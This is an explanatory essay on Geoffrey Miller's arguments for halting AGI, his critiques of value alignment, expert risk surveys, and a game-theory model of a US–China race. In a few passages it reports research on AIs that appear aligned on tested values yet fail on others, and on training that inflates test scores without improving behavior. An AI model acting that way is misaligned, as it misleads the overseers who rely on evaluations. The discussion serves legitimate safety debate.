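# Geoffrey Miller's case for halting AGI and stigmatizing its developers

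## Geoffrey Miller's career and how he came to oppose AGI

Geoffrey Miller, born in 1965, is an American evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico. He argues that humanity should stop trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any cognitive task a capable human can, and that the public should treat the people building it as wrongdoers. He fears artificial superintelligence (ASI) more. ASI would be far more capable than all humans together, and he expects it to follow soon after AGI. He does not want to ban narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as finding a route or matching couples, and he advises Keeper, a matchmaking start-up that uses it.

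Miller worked on neural networks and robots around 1990, then left the field partly because it worried him. He spent most of the next three decades studying courtship, intelligence and moral display. Around 2015 he returned to AI through a movement whose strategy he now attacks.

### From neural networks to human nature

Miller studied biology and psychology at Columbia and went to Stanford in 1987 for a doctorate in cognitive psychology. His supervisor, Roger Shepard, had just hired Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, which Miller described as pure accident in a podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. Cosmides and Tooby were developing what became evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as an information-processing system shaped by natural selection. Miller "happened to hang out with them" and became fascinated by their work.

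He also learned machine learning from the neural-network researcher David Rumelhart. In *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, a mid-2025 interview with Liron Shapira, Miller said that his first ten or twenty publications were in that field. Shapira said the most cited of these was about using genetic algorithms to design neural networks. These algorithms generate many candidate designs, keep the best, then mix and mutate them over many generations. As a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Sussex, Miller worked on evolutionary robotics and on autonomous agents, systems that make decisions and act in the world without waiting for a prompt. Recalling this period almost thirty years later, he told Shapira that by 1996 the prospect had begun to "freak me out" and that he doubted this was an ethical career.

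Miller spent about nine years in temporary posts in Britain and Germany while pursuing a career in human evolution, which he blames on search committees that assumed any Darwinian psychologist was on the far right. The University of New Mexico eventually hired him and gave him tenure in 2008. He also taught online for a year for the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. He told Art Keller in *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II* that the students there seemed to think in terms of generations. That impression underlies his doubts that China would rush to build AGI.

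Two of Miller's books apply signaling theory, the idea that much human behavior advertises traits that other people cannot see directly. *The Mating Mind* (2000) argues that much of what seems most human, including art and moral excellence, evolved because our ancestors chose mates who displayed it. *Virtue Signaling* (2019), a collection of essays on politics and free speech, argues that people take moral stands partly to show others what sort of person they are. Miller calls signaling the main theme of his career, and it carries over to AI. A job at a famous AI laboratory pays well, but it also wins admiration, friends and partners. If the same job came to signal recklessness, some of the people doing it might leave.

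Miller is still not a specialist in present-day AI. He did his technical work in the 1990s, and in mid-2025 he told Shapira that he didn't subscribe to any chatbot and mostly encountered AI in Google's search answers. He brings views about people, and he knows that such views can be wrong. In *Is evolutionary psychology just a bunch of "just so" stories?*, a 2023 interview with Spencer Greenberg, he described two colleagues' theory that women's taste in men shifts around the fertile days of the month. The logic seemed nearly ironclad and drew on evidence from thousands of species. After about twenty years of testing, the shifts turned out to be weaker than anyone in the field had expected, and Miller stopped teaching them as large effects. His claims about ASI have not been tested in this way, and the most important ones could not be tested safely.

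### The way back to AI

Miller's picture of a good future with ASI came from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which he read in the early 1990s. In them, superintelligent "Minds" run a galactic society while trillions of humans live long, pleasant lives and decide nothing important. He told Shapira that this might be the best realistic outcome, but he objects to trying to reach it quickly.

That objection grew out of his reading in two overlapping communities. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, was an early funder of AI safety work. The rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong, helped start the study of whether AI could drive humanity extinct. In these circles, Miller read LessWrong's best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's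 goals and behavior fit what humans want or value. As he read more, he found it less plausible that anyone should hurry to build AGI.

Shapira asked Miller for his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Miller said 50%, with wide margins of error, and at a conference in September 2025 he said "well over 50%". He has offered no calculation for either figure. He told Shapira he thought sensible choices could lower the risk to 5% this century and very stupid ones could raise it to 80%. So Miller sees most of the danger as depending on people's choices. He said the strongest influence people have is whether they respect or stigmatize the AI industry, ahead of regulation and treaties.

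Miller also thinks on a long time scale. He considers extinction in 2200 just as bad as extinction within ten years, and would count another 10,000 years of human civilization without AI as a win. He supports a pause in AGI and ASI development, either for a fixed time or until someone shows that it is safe, and the pause he has in mind could outlast everyone now alive. Many other supporters hope for a pause of a few decades. When Shapira, who shares his 50% estimate, told him that 50 or 100 years of careful work might be enough before handing over to a good AI, Miller answered "maybe".

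### From essays on values to a campaign

His writing on AI since then falls within about four years:

- **2022.** A series of essays on human values, among them "AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?", which Miller then defended in the comments on LessWrong.
- **May 2023.** A forecast that a moral backlash would probably slow AGI development. Its key term is moral stigmatization: treating an activity as evil and those who take part in it as tainted, so that others shun them. In the same year he signed the one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
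- **May 2024.** "A tale of two Sams", an attack on Sam Altman of OpenAI and on EA's patience with the AI companies.
- **September 2025.** A talk at NatCon, the annual conference of national conservatism, a movement on the American right that builds on nation, religion and family.
- **March 2026.** A short post arguing that ASI will not "magically" cure all diseases and solve aging.

As of June 2026, the longevity post was the latest entry on Miller's page at the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He told Shapira that he thinks he has signed every statement on AI safety that reached him by email.

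Soon after predicting a backlash against AI, Miller began working to bring it about. In his May 2023 essay, he declined to say whether the backlash would be good or bad. A couple of months later, he told Keller that stigmatization was probably a faster and more powerful brake on reckless AI development than regulation, and that the methods of cancel culture, which had once been used against him, would for once have a deserving target. By 2025 he was asking audiences to join in.

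### The quarrel with effective altruism

Miller is a member of the EA movement he criticizes. In April 2023, he published an updated syllabus for his college course on the psychology of EA, and he has about 9,000 karma points from votes on the EA Forum. He told Shapira that he values the respect of his EA friends more than that of most academic colleagues because his EA friends are smarter.

Miller objects to the EA movement's early bet on AGI companies. EA donors and investors helped fund OpenAI and then Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 with a promise to put safety first. 80,000 Hours, an EA career advice organization, encouraged people to work at both. The reasoning was roughly that someone would build AGI whatever EA did, so it had better be someone careful, and that safety-minded employees could steer a company from the inside in ways that outside critics could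 not.

*A tale of two Sams* was Miller's first full-length attack on that bet. The two Sams are OpenAI's Sam Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried, a major EA donor whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Miller wrote that EAs had spent thousands of hours asking how they missed the signs in Bankman-Fried, and were now missing them again in Altman. He pointed to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman, the collapse of the company's Superalignment team and the non-disparagement agreements it had imposed on staff. He asked whether EAs should keep sending talented young people into the industry when so many of them quit in frustration, and answered "I don't know". He added a note that he had written the piece hastily and with emotion.

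The best reply came in the comments, from a reader named Scott. He granted that Altman was cut-throat, and said the same of Bill Gates and Elon Musk. But he called it "a wild leap" to go from one man's shady practices to writing off every AI company. He argued that politicians and activists are no purer than executives, so a movement that refuses to deal with untrustworthy people will have nobody left to deal with. Scott recommended keeping some distance from Altman, describing him honestly, pressing good advice on him where it would not cost the business much, and spreading effort over many strategies.

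In his reply, Miller conceded that stigmatization "doesn't do nuance well" and requires sorting the world into bad actors and everyone else, but he saw no other practical way to slow the industry down. When another commenter warned that open war would lead the companies to cut off everyone in AI safety, Miller said he did not much care. He thought asking OpenAI to pause until it had solved alignment was about as promising as asking the meat company Cargill to slow down its chicken production until it found more humane methods.

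EA's own history complicates the chicken comparison. Animal campaigners threatened food companies' reputations, then bargained with them, and persuaded many to give up eggs from caged hens. Those campaigns needed pressure, which counts against relying on friendly persuasion. But they also needed people on both sides who were still on speaking terms, and Miller is willing to lose that.

A commenter named Linch argued that societies do better when they shape institutions and incentives than when they rely on personal integrity. He guessed that a company is a worse structure for building AI safely than the plausible alternatives. This supports Miller's conclusion without his premise about Altman, and it fits better with what Miller wrote later. In LessWrong comments from 2025 and early 2026, Miller extended the charge to Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that EAs and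 rationalists had trusted OpenAI and "were fooled once", then trusted Anthropic and "were fooled twice". He accused both companies of breaking most of their safety commitments, without going through them one by one. He blamed human nature, arguing that almost anyone, however principled, will give way when offered billions of dollars and the thrill of building ASI. If so, the fault lies in the offer, and Altman's personality explains rather little.

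In the same comments, Miller criticized people who do safety research inside the companies. Too much of that work, he wrote, is "safety-washing," well-paid public relations that lets people feel they are helping humanity without upsetting friends who build the systems. He complained that others had joined effective accelerationism (e/acc), a mostly online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, or had come to see humanity as a disposable stepping-stone. That last attitude is close to AI successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

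He is not alone in this within EA. One participant in the EA Forum discussion *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* observes that few EAs start synthetic virology companies to do "biocontainment better than the competitors", though the same argument would apply there, that if someone is going to run the dangerous experiments, it should be someone responsible. Those who defend working in AI laboratories therefore have to explain why AI differs from virology. They might answer that the race was already under way or that safety researchers need access to the strongest models.

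They can also dispute how much harm the bet did. In another Forum discussion, *The AI people have been right a lot*, a commenter suggests that AI would have developed in much the same way without any input from EA, because customers dislike black boxes, which gave companies their own reasons to study how their models work. Anthropic's founders were well known in their field and could probably have raised money from ordinary venture capitalists. If so, EA did not create the race, and Miller's charge is weaker. But this defense also implies that EA failed to steer the companies, which was its whole reason for getting involved.

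Miller wrote that he saw "zero prospect" of technical safety work slowing reckless development. Many safety researchers could agree and carry on, because they are trying to find out how to make powerful systems safe, not to slow development. If they succeed in time, the speed matters much less. Calling their work a cover for the companies is fair only if it cannot succeed, or cannot succeed soon enough. Miller believes this is so, and told Shapira he had a hunch, which he said he could not prove, that alignment is unsolvable in principle. His case against EA's strategy depends heavily on that hunch.

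## Whether AI can be aligned with people who disagree

Miller's first essay on human values, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), raises a problem that would remain even if engineers could give an AI any goals they chose. People disagree, within families as well as between nations, and an AI that serves several people sometimes has to favor one of them. Miller thought alignment researchers mostly pictured either a single user with one set of preferences or all of humanity with a shared wish to survive, and he asked about the harder cases in between.

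### A household of five and an army platoon

One of his examples is a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. A leading proposal at the time was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI starts out unsure what a person wants and infers it from what the person says and does. Suppose the robot uses this method to learn exactly what all five want, and how badly. One night the grandparent asks it to unlock the front door, which the parents have told it to keep locked. The robot still needs a rule for whose wish prevails. It could try to learn that rule from the family too, but the teenager and the parents will probably disagree about it as well.

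The platoon case is harder because the buyer, the users and the people at risk are all different. The Pentagon buys an AI to give tactical advice, hoping to win with few avoidable casualties. In the field, the AI learns from a lieutenant and several sergeants, who all want to win and survive but differ in their career plans and appetite for risk. The ordinary soldiers have their own concerns, as do a few hundred enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians, whom treaties protect but who have no part in training the AI. Miller asked whether "alignment" meant alignment with the buyer, the most frequent user, the person most affected, or whoever was most likely to sue.

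Miller guessed there was at least a 70% chance that someone had already dealt with the question thoroughly. Economists have studied its general form. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. People still hold elections, but every voting method has some defect, so choosing one is partly a political decision, and would be even with more data about what voters want.

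Commenters on LessWrong mostly argued that an AI could do a great deal of good before reaching this difficulty. One of them, Charlie, was content for an AI that runs traffic lights to serve whoever bought it. He worried about the far more powerful systems that laboratories would build without needing a buyer, but thought those could still improve the world in ways that would please almost everyone, such as by saving people who are dying of cancer.

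Miller agreed in principle, but said that in practice people were finding it harder to agree on anything political. Governments spend little on longevity research, and billions of people think death is natural and good. Those people might regard an AI that invented regenerative medicine as evil.

Miller treats two kinds of disagreement as one. Someone can oppose public spending on longevity, or believe that a life ought to end, and still want their own tumor removed. An AI that offered the cure and let people refuse it would wrong very few of them. Miller's argument is stronger where nobody can opt out. If most people stopped dying of old age, those who declined the treatment would still have to live with the resulting changes to pensions, inheritance and politics.

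Another commenter proposed a less demanding standard for alignment. An AI could obey the relevant human authority within existing human rights law, and nobody would need to agree on the best values. Alignment would mean ruling out a range of horrible outcomes, above all human extinction. The commenter could accept a US government whose values differed from their own, as long as it didn't decide to kill them.

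Miller replied to a similar comment that some antinatalists and eco-extremists want humanity to die out, so even survival doesn't have unanimous support. That's true, but a ban on extinction doesn't need their consent, any more than a law against murder needs the consent of murderers. In the same discussion, Miller said that most people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, assault as worse than theft, and theft as worse than voluntary trade. That agreement seems enough to support a minimum standard.

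His other, better answer is that an AI that avoids causing human extinction and otherwise obeys its owners can still help one company, nation or religion dominate the rest. Adding human rights law to the minimum standard would help, but governments enforce that law so loosely that, as one reader observed, an AI that followed it rigidly would change how governments work. The standard becomes controversial soon after it requires more than keeping people alive.

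### Religion and the values people ought to have

A week later, in *The religion problem in AI alignment* (2022), Miller turned to religion, the disagreement he thought his colleagues were most likely to overlook. He counted about 5.9 billion Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists among 8 billion people, and put the religious share at over 80% once followers of folk religions were added. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 86% were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Miller is an atheist, but he doubted that religion would fade before AGI arrived, because the countries with the highest birth rates are also very religious.

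Miller argued that if alignment means alignment with human values, much of it must be alignment with religious values, and some of these look impossible to learn. A machine that learns from rewards tries actions and adjusts to the results. For a very devout Christian or Muslim, nothing in this life matters even a trillionth as much as getting into heaven, but there is no feedback from heaven to learn from, and Miller asked where AI researchers would get that training data. Devout Buddhists pose a different problem, because they may most want to stop having strong preferences.

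The afterlife argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI could learn what a particular Muslim believes God asks of her and help her do it without knowing where her soul will go. Priests and imams have no data about the afterlife either, and they still help believers live as their faith requires. A Christian reader named Sonia added that she and many other devout Christians think relatively little about the afterlife and mainly want to glorify God on earth. Conflict between faiths is the more serious difficulty. If one faith wants help converting people and another wants help keeping them, an AI can't satisfy both, however much it learns about them. Miller imagined religions using AI to recruit members, watch believers and identify heretics, and thought this could start an arms race as dangerous as one between states.

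He also forecast that religious leaders would notice AI and judge it, and that some would condemn it. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (Newsweek, November 2026) described its subject as protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Pope has judged AI, as Miller expected, but the forecast was fairly safe because it allowed for positive, very negative or even aggressive judgments. The Pope also doesn't seem to share Miller's doubts about agreement. He told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles are already known but that the institutions to apply them are missing, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026). The Pope's statements matter for Miller's later appeal to religious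 conservatives, but they do little to support his claim that their values can't be built into a machine.

A commenter named Zach thought the whole essay missed what alignment researchers do, which is try to see what is happening inside an AI, get it to report what it thinks, and make it do what people tell it. Zach argued that none of this depends much on what people value, so research that took religion seriously would look just like research that ignored it. Zach added that many researchers think the hard part is making an AI that doesn't kill everyone, and that getting from there to one everybody likes is comparatively easy.

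Miller replied that he had thought "alignment with what humans want was the whole point of alignment". The two were partly arguing about the word "alignment", which Zach used to mean control of an AI and Miller used to mean the choice of what to do with that control. Zach is right that an atheist and a Hindu need the same tools for detecting a deceptive AI. But success at control makes Miller's question more urgent, because each side in a religious or national conflict would want to own a powerful AI that does exactly what it's told. In 2022 Miller still wanted "a huge amount" of money and talent to go into aligning AI with people's secular values, regardless of what happened with their religious values.

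Wei Dai, another commenter, worried instead that alignment with religious values might succeed. An AI aligned with a user who highly valued faith might protect that faith from every doubt, and so lock a person, or a civilization, into false beliefs. Dai preferred that AI help people reason well, and expected that this would eventually lead many of them to leave their religion.

Miller argued that an AI could serve either people's values as they are, including fundamentalist, ethnonationalist and sociopathic ones, or the values people would have if they were wiser. In the second case, he said, somebody would have to decide what counts as wiser, and the AI would become an instrument of mass indoctrination. Dai tried to avoid both problems by distinguishing between teaching people how to reason and teaching them what to conclude. Miller answered that religious people have their own ideas about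 how to reason, and might teach faith over reason or revelation over evidence. Dai conceded that nobody yet understands good reasoning well enough to teach it this way, and expected indoctrination in practice.

The best-known attempt to escape the dilemma is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. Miller objected that they might not agree. A later proposal, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, draws on Miller's own field to define the "human values" that any such scheme needs. That could identify what people have in common, but it would not settle their differences.

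Dai's worry also seems less pressing for an AI that a person can question and overrule. Dai reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted many people would want an AI that locked in their beliefs. Millions of believers already use libraries that contain arguments against their religion. The dilemma is most severe for a single ASI that acts for everyone, which is also what Miller most wants to prevent. When a reader suggested a "Long Reflection", a long period of working out which values are right before acting on them, Miller agreed that it might be advisable.

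### Values inside one person

Three further essays argue that even one person is harder to align with than researchers assume. In *The heterogeneity of human value types* (2022), Miller objected to treating every value as a number in one sum. Standard utility theory, which describes choices by how strongly a person prefers each outcome, makes no basic distinction between a taste for one flavor of jelly bean and a Muslim's taboo against pork. But people will give up a favorite flavor for small change and may refuse to break a religious taboo at any price. An AI that has learned someone's tastes in food and films may still get their religion or politics wrong, so Miller wanted developers to test each kind of value separately.

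Miller himself granted the main objection, that an AI trained on every book, video, purchase and sermon could in principle work out the whole structure of human values without reading any psychology. Today's language models already partly do this, and can easily explain why pork isn't like jelly beans. Miller then asked how anyone would know that the AI had built this understanding into its decisions, a question that has held up better.

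*EA's brain-over-body bias* (2022) claims that bodies have interests that brains don't state. A body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within limits much as a thermostat does, and Miller counts this as a kind of goal. His clearest case is a teenager with anorexia who tells her AI assistant that she shouldn't eat today, while sensors show that her heart is in danger. If the assistant obeyed, it would help her starve. But he thinks the AI might side with the brain in other cases, as when a dying patient in severe pain has signed a living will refusing treatment, so the body's interests don't settle the matter either. Doctors already face these conflicts and handle them partly by asking whether a patient is competent to decide. An AI would need a similar test, and people disagree about what it should be.

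Miller returned to the problem of control in *Biomimetic alignment* (2023). He suggested that genes relate to the brains they build roughly as humans would relate to an ASI, since both are slower and stupider than the thing that is supposed to serve them. He described a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which each creature had one network that chose its actions and another, set by its genes, that judged how well things were going. The creatures learned to do more of whatever the second network rewarded, so if it rewarded running toward predators, they got better at that. Over many generations, selection improved the judging networks by killing the creatures that had bad ones. In real animals, this process took over 500 million years and, by Miller's count, quadrillions of failures, which humans can't safely repeat with ASI.

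Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain's reward system, objected that evolution solves every problem by vast trial and error, even problems that are simple for an engineer. The number of animals that died in the process is therefore not evidence of how hard alignment is for people who can plan. Byrnes accepted the weaker claim that there may be no shortcut to a good reward system. He called that an open question and was spending most of his working time on it.

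### Shard Theory and the evidence from twins

Miller's most technical essay, from October 2022, attacked Shard Theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how people come to have values. Pope was a doctoral student, and Turner was a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations because it led to rewards in the past. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After this happens enough times, the person comes to value friendship.

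Pope and Turner thought that genes supply fairly crude reward circuits and that most of the rest is learned. They reasoned that a genome can't specify where in a particular brain the concept of death will form, so it can't directly wire that concept to fear. If true, this would be encouraging for alignment, because developers also choose rewards and let a network learn, and humans would be an example of that process producing human values.

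Miller called this a relatively "blank slate" view that gives human nature too small a role. He cited a 2015 review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation between people, and growing up in the same family usually accounted for very little. Researchers have also found genetic influence on political, religious and moral attitudes. Miller added that genetic influence on some traits grows with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, whereas he expected a theory based on learning to predict a decline.

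Whether this evidence counts against Shard Theory depends on what the percentages measure. Let A be the share of the variation in an attitude that comes from genes, and C the share that comes from the family environment twins have in common. Identical twins have the same genes, so in a simple model the correlation between them is A + C. Fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so their correlation is A/2 + C. The difference between the two correlations is A/2, and doubling it gives the heritability, A.

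For example, if a trait's correlation is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, its heritability is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4. The shared family environment accounts for 0.1, and the other 0.5 comes from everything else, including measurement error.

Respect for authority could have a heritability of 0.4 for different reasons. Genes might build that respect directly into the brain, more strongly in some people than in others. Or genes might only make some children find disorder more unpleasant, so that nobody is born with a political attitude but those children come to respect authority after years of experience. Pope's reply to Miller relied on this distinction. He argued that Shard Theory describes how genes influence values and doesn't predict any particular level of heritability. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values,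 which is close to the figure Miller used against him.

The reply is right about the main point. A trait can even be entirely genetic and have almost no heritability. People have two legs because of their genes, but differences in the number of legs come mostly from accidents. Gamma and Liebrenz, in *Rethinking heritability*, distinguish the technical concept of heritability, a share of the variation in a population, from a more common biological one, and the two are easy to confuse.

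Byrnes writes in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that genes go a long way toward predicting personality and that people learn their goals and preferences during their lives, two views that Miller set against each other. He explains the effect of age by saying that a child with an inborn leaning toward authoritarian politics may never have heard an authoritarian argument, while an adult has had time to find the ideas that suit him. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar process in which inborn signals direct human children toward faces and voices and young squirrels toward acorns, which shapes what each learns.

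Miller's criticism of the word "crude" is stronger. Byrnes, whose work influenced Shard Theory, told Miller he thought the brain's reward circuitry was quite complicated. He guessed that a decent description of one part, the hypothalamus, might take a few thousand lines of code. If so, developers who hope to copy the human recipe have more to copy. *Shard theory*, a later comparison of the theory with psychology and neuroscience, found that it fits learning by reward but leaves out much of what people learn from one another, which probably supplies most of the ideas behind their long-term plans.

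The twin studies mostly miss the influence of culture. They usually compare people within one society, so they can find that family matters little even when the society matters a great deal. By Miller's own figures, Pakistan is 96% Muslim and Mexico 90% Christian, and nobody would attribute that difference to genes. Heritability gives some reason to expect that people with the same schooling will keep disagreeing, but it does little to explain the disagreements between civilizations that worried him in the religion essay.

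### How developers choose now

AI companies have since begun to publish their answers to "which humans?". Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. In both, roughly, the company's rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's wishes. In Miller's household, whoever set up the robot would decide how much the others could ask of it. In the platoon, the Pentagon's instructions would take priority over the lieutenant's, and the civilians would depend on whatever protections the company and the Pentagon had written in.

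That rule is workable and more explicit than anything Miller had to criticize in 2022, but it doesn't give the excluded people a reason to accept it. In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, the blogger mlevin77 argues that any call for alignment starts from some cultural point of view, and this applies to a constitution written by a company in San Francisco. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changed some of its rules in response, but it kept the final decision.

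Researchers on pluralistic alignment are trying to make models serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways to do this. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular outlook on request, or give each answer as often as a given population would. These methods suit a chatbot, because a Catholic and an atheist can ask the same model about euthanasia and each get a fair account of their own view. They help much less when an AI has to act. For example, a robot must either unlock a grandparent's door or leave it locked.

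Writing values down also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. Kutasov and colleagues found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training older Claude models on documents about the constitution, and on stories of AIs behaving well, improved their behavior in situations quite different from the training material. Training them on cases that resembled a particular test raised their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The companies have not yet disproved Miller's 2022 warning that an AI could look aligned on the values its developers tested and fail on the others.

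## Whether AGI development should stop

If nobody can yet confirm that a powerful AI has the values its developers intended, one response is to stop building more powerful ones. At NatCon in September 2025, Miller called for a worldwide shutdown of ASI development, "with extreme prejudice, right now", backed by treaties and aggressive enforcement. He said the industry was playing Russian roulette with the whole species, and that people in AI were only arguing over whether the revolver's six chambers held one round (17% odds) or five (83%). He put his own p(doom) at "well over 50%".

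Stopping ASI in practice means stopping AGI too, because an AI that can do any human job can also do AI research. Miller would allow narrow AI, but in his talk he set no threshold for what he would ban. The leading models are already far from narrow. Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, points out that the models best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either. A ban would therefore have to limit something measurable, such as computing power or the use of AI to build AI, and each limit would cover different systems.

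Miller once suggested a pause of "just a few centuries". A reader named Manuel told him this seemed extremely unlikely, at least until AI caused harm as unmistakable as the first nuclear test. Miller conceded that it might not be likely, but said he had mainly wanted people to think on the right time scale. He regards advanced AI as a "major evolutionary transition", comparable to the origin of multicellular life or human intelligence. Technology companies plan by the quarter, but such transitions normally take hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of years.

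The comparison shows how much is at stake, but not how long to wait. Earlier transitions were slow because natural selection is slow, and nobody was using the time to make them safer. A pause reduces the danger permanently only if people learn something during it. Otherwise it only postpones the danger, though Miller would still count that as a gain.

### What experts believe

Miller told the NatCon audience that the more people know about AI, the higher their p(doom) generally is. An EA Forum reader called Arepo saw no evidence for this. Thousands of people at Google, Meta and elsewhere understand AI well and keep building it. Campaigners publicize it when a famous researcher becomes more worried, but hardly anyone has a reason to publicize the researchers who read the arguments and remain unconvinced.

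Miller then narrowed his claim to knowledge of AI *risks and safety*. He added that company employees have strong incentives not to learn much about them, since they might lose their peace of mind or their careers. Arepo replied that people who have never thought about the subject start with almost no concern, which can only rise, so the first increase doesn't show what further study would do. People who are already worried also tend to read more about it.

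Surveys count against Miller's original claim. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% put the chance at 10% or more. Concern was therefore common, but Miller's figure was far from typical. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 56% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

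The narrower claim has better support. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with the standard ideas in AI safety. But the causation could be reversed, as Arepo suggests, with concern leading people to learn those ideas. A better test is to give skeptics the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues did roughly this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), where skeptics and worried experts spent eight weeks examining each other's reasoning. At the end, the median risk estimate was 0.12% among skeptics and 20% among worried experts, and neither group had moved much. All these figures predate the advances of 2026.

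### Racing off a cliff

The most common objection to a halt is that China would build ASI instead. Miller answers that the race would destroy both the United States and China, and that the only winner would be the ASI. He argues that once both governments see this, they can easily agree to stop, and neither will be tempted to cheat, because secretly building ASI would be suicide.

A small game with invented numbers illustrates where this works. Two countries each choose to build ASI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If either builds, there is a chance *p* that everyone dies, which counts as −100. If they survive, the winner of the race gets +10 and the loser −5.

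If the rival holds back, building is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, which is above 0 only if *p* is below 1/11, about 9%. A government that shared Miller's estimate would gain nothing by cheating on a ban its rival was keeping.

Now suppose the rival builds anyway. Holding back is worth −5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. Joining the race, with even odds of winning and no increase in *p*, is worth 2.5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. Joining is better by 7.5(1 − *p*), which is positive for any *p* below 1. With *p* at 50%, one country's payoffs are:

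| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −52.5 |
| **Build** | −45 | −48.75 |

Each country does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint is stable, as Miller says, but so is a race that both countries expect to end badly. To hold back, a government therefore needs some assurance that its rival will do the same, as well as fear of ASI. The more it fears ASI, the less assurance it needs. At a *p* of 50%, it should hold back unless it is more than 92% sure that its rival will build. At 10%, a 13% chance that the rival will build is enough to make racing the better choice. At 5%, the median in Grace's survey, each country does better by building no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did.

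Other numbers would change these results. If a second competitor made both sides hurry and raised the chance of extinction from 50% to 54%, staying out would be better even if the rival builds. A government that rated extinction at −1,000 would break a mutual ban only if it thought *p* was below about 1%.

Miller's reasons for trusting China are fairly thin. He told Keller that Americans underestimate its patience, and that if AI is going to be good for humanity, it will still be good in 100 years. Keller, who used to work on nuclear and missile proliferation, agreed that the Communist Party would hardly rush to build something that could take control away from it. But he worried that a country which believes its power is peaking may act while it still can. Miller's argument depends on China's leaders understanding the extinction risk, and he admitted that he didn't know whether they do.

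He also said that his first allegiance is to the human species, and that he cares less about which power dominates in a given decade. For someone with no stake in who wins, the +10 and the −5 both become 0 and there is no reason to join a race, but few governments think that way.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders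 had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026).

None of this commits either country to stopping or even slowing down. Each side can use an incident channel to warn the other about an accident, but to find out whether a secret project exists, it would need some way to track the other's chips and inspect its data centers. Still, both governments now talk about control of AI as a shared concern, and Miller's plan could not begin without that.

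### The cost of waiting

Accelerationists answer that delay also kills people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that any slowing of AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he predicted faster growth in productivity and wages, and said the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI.

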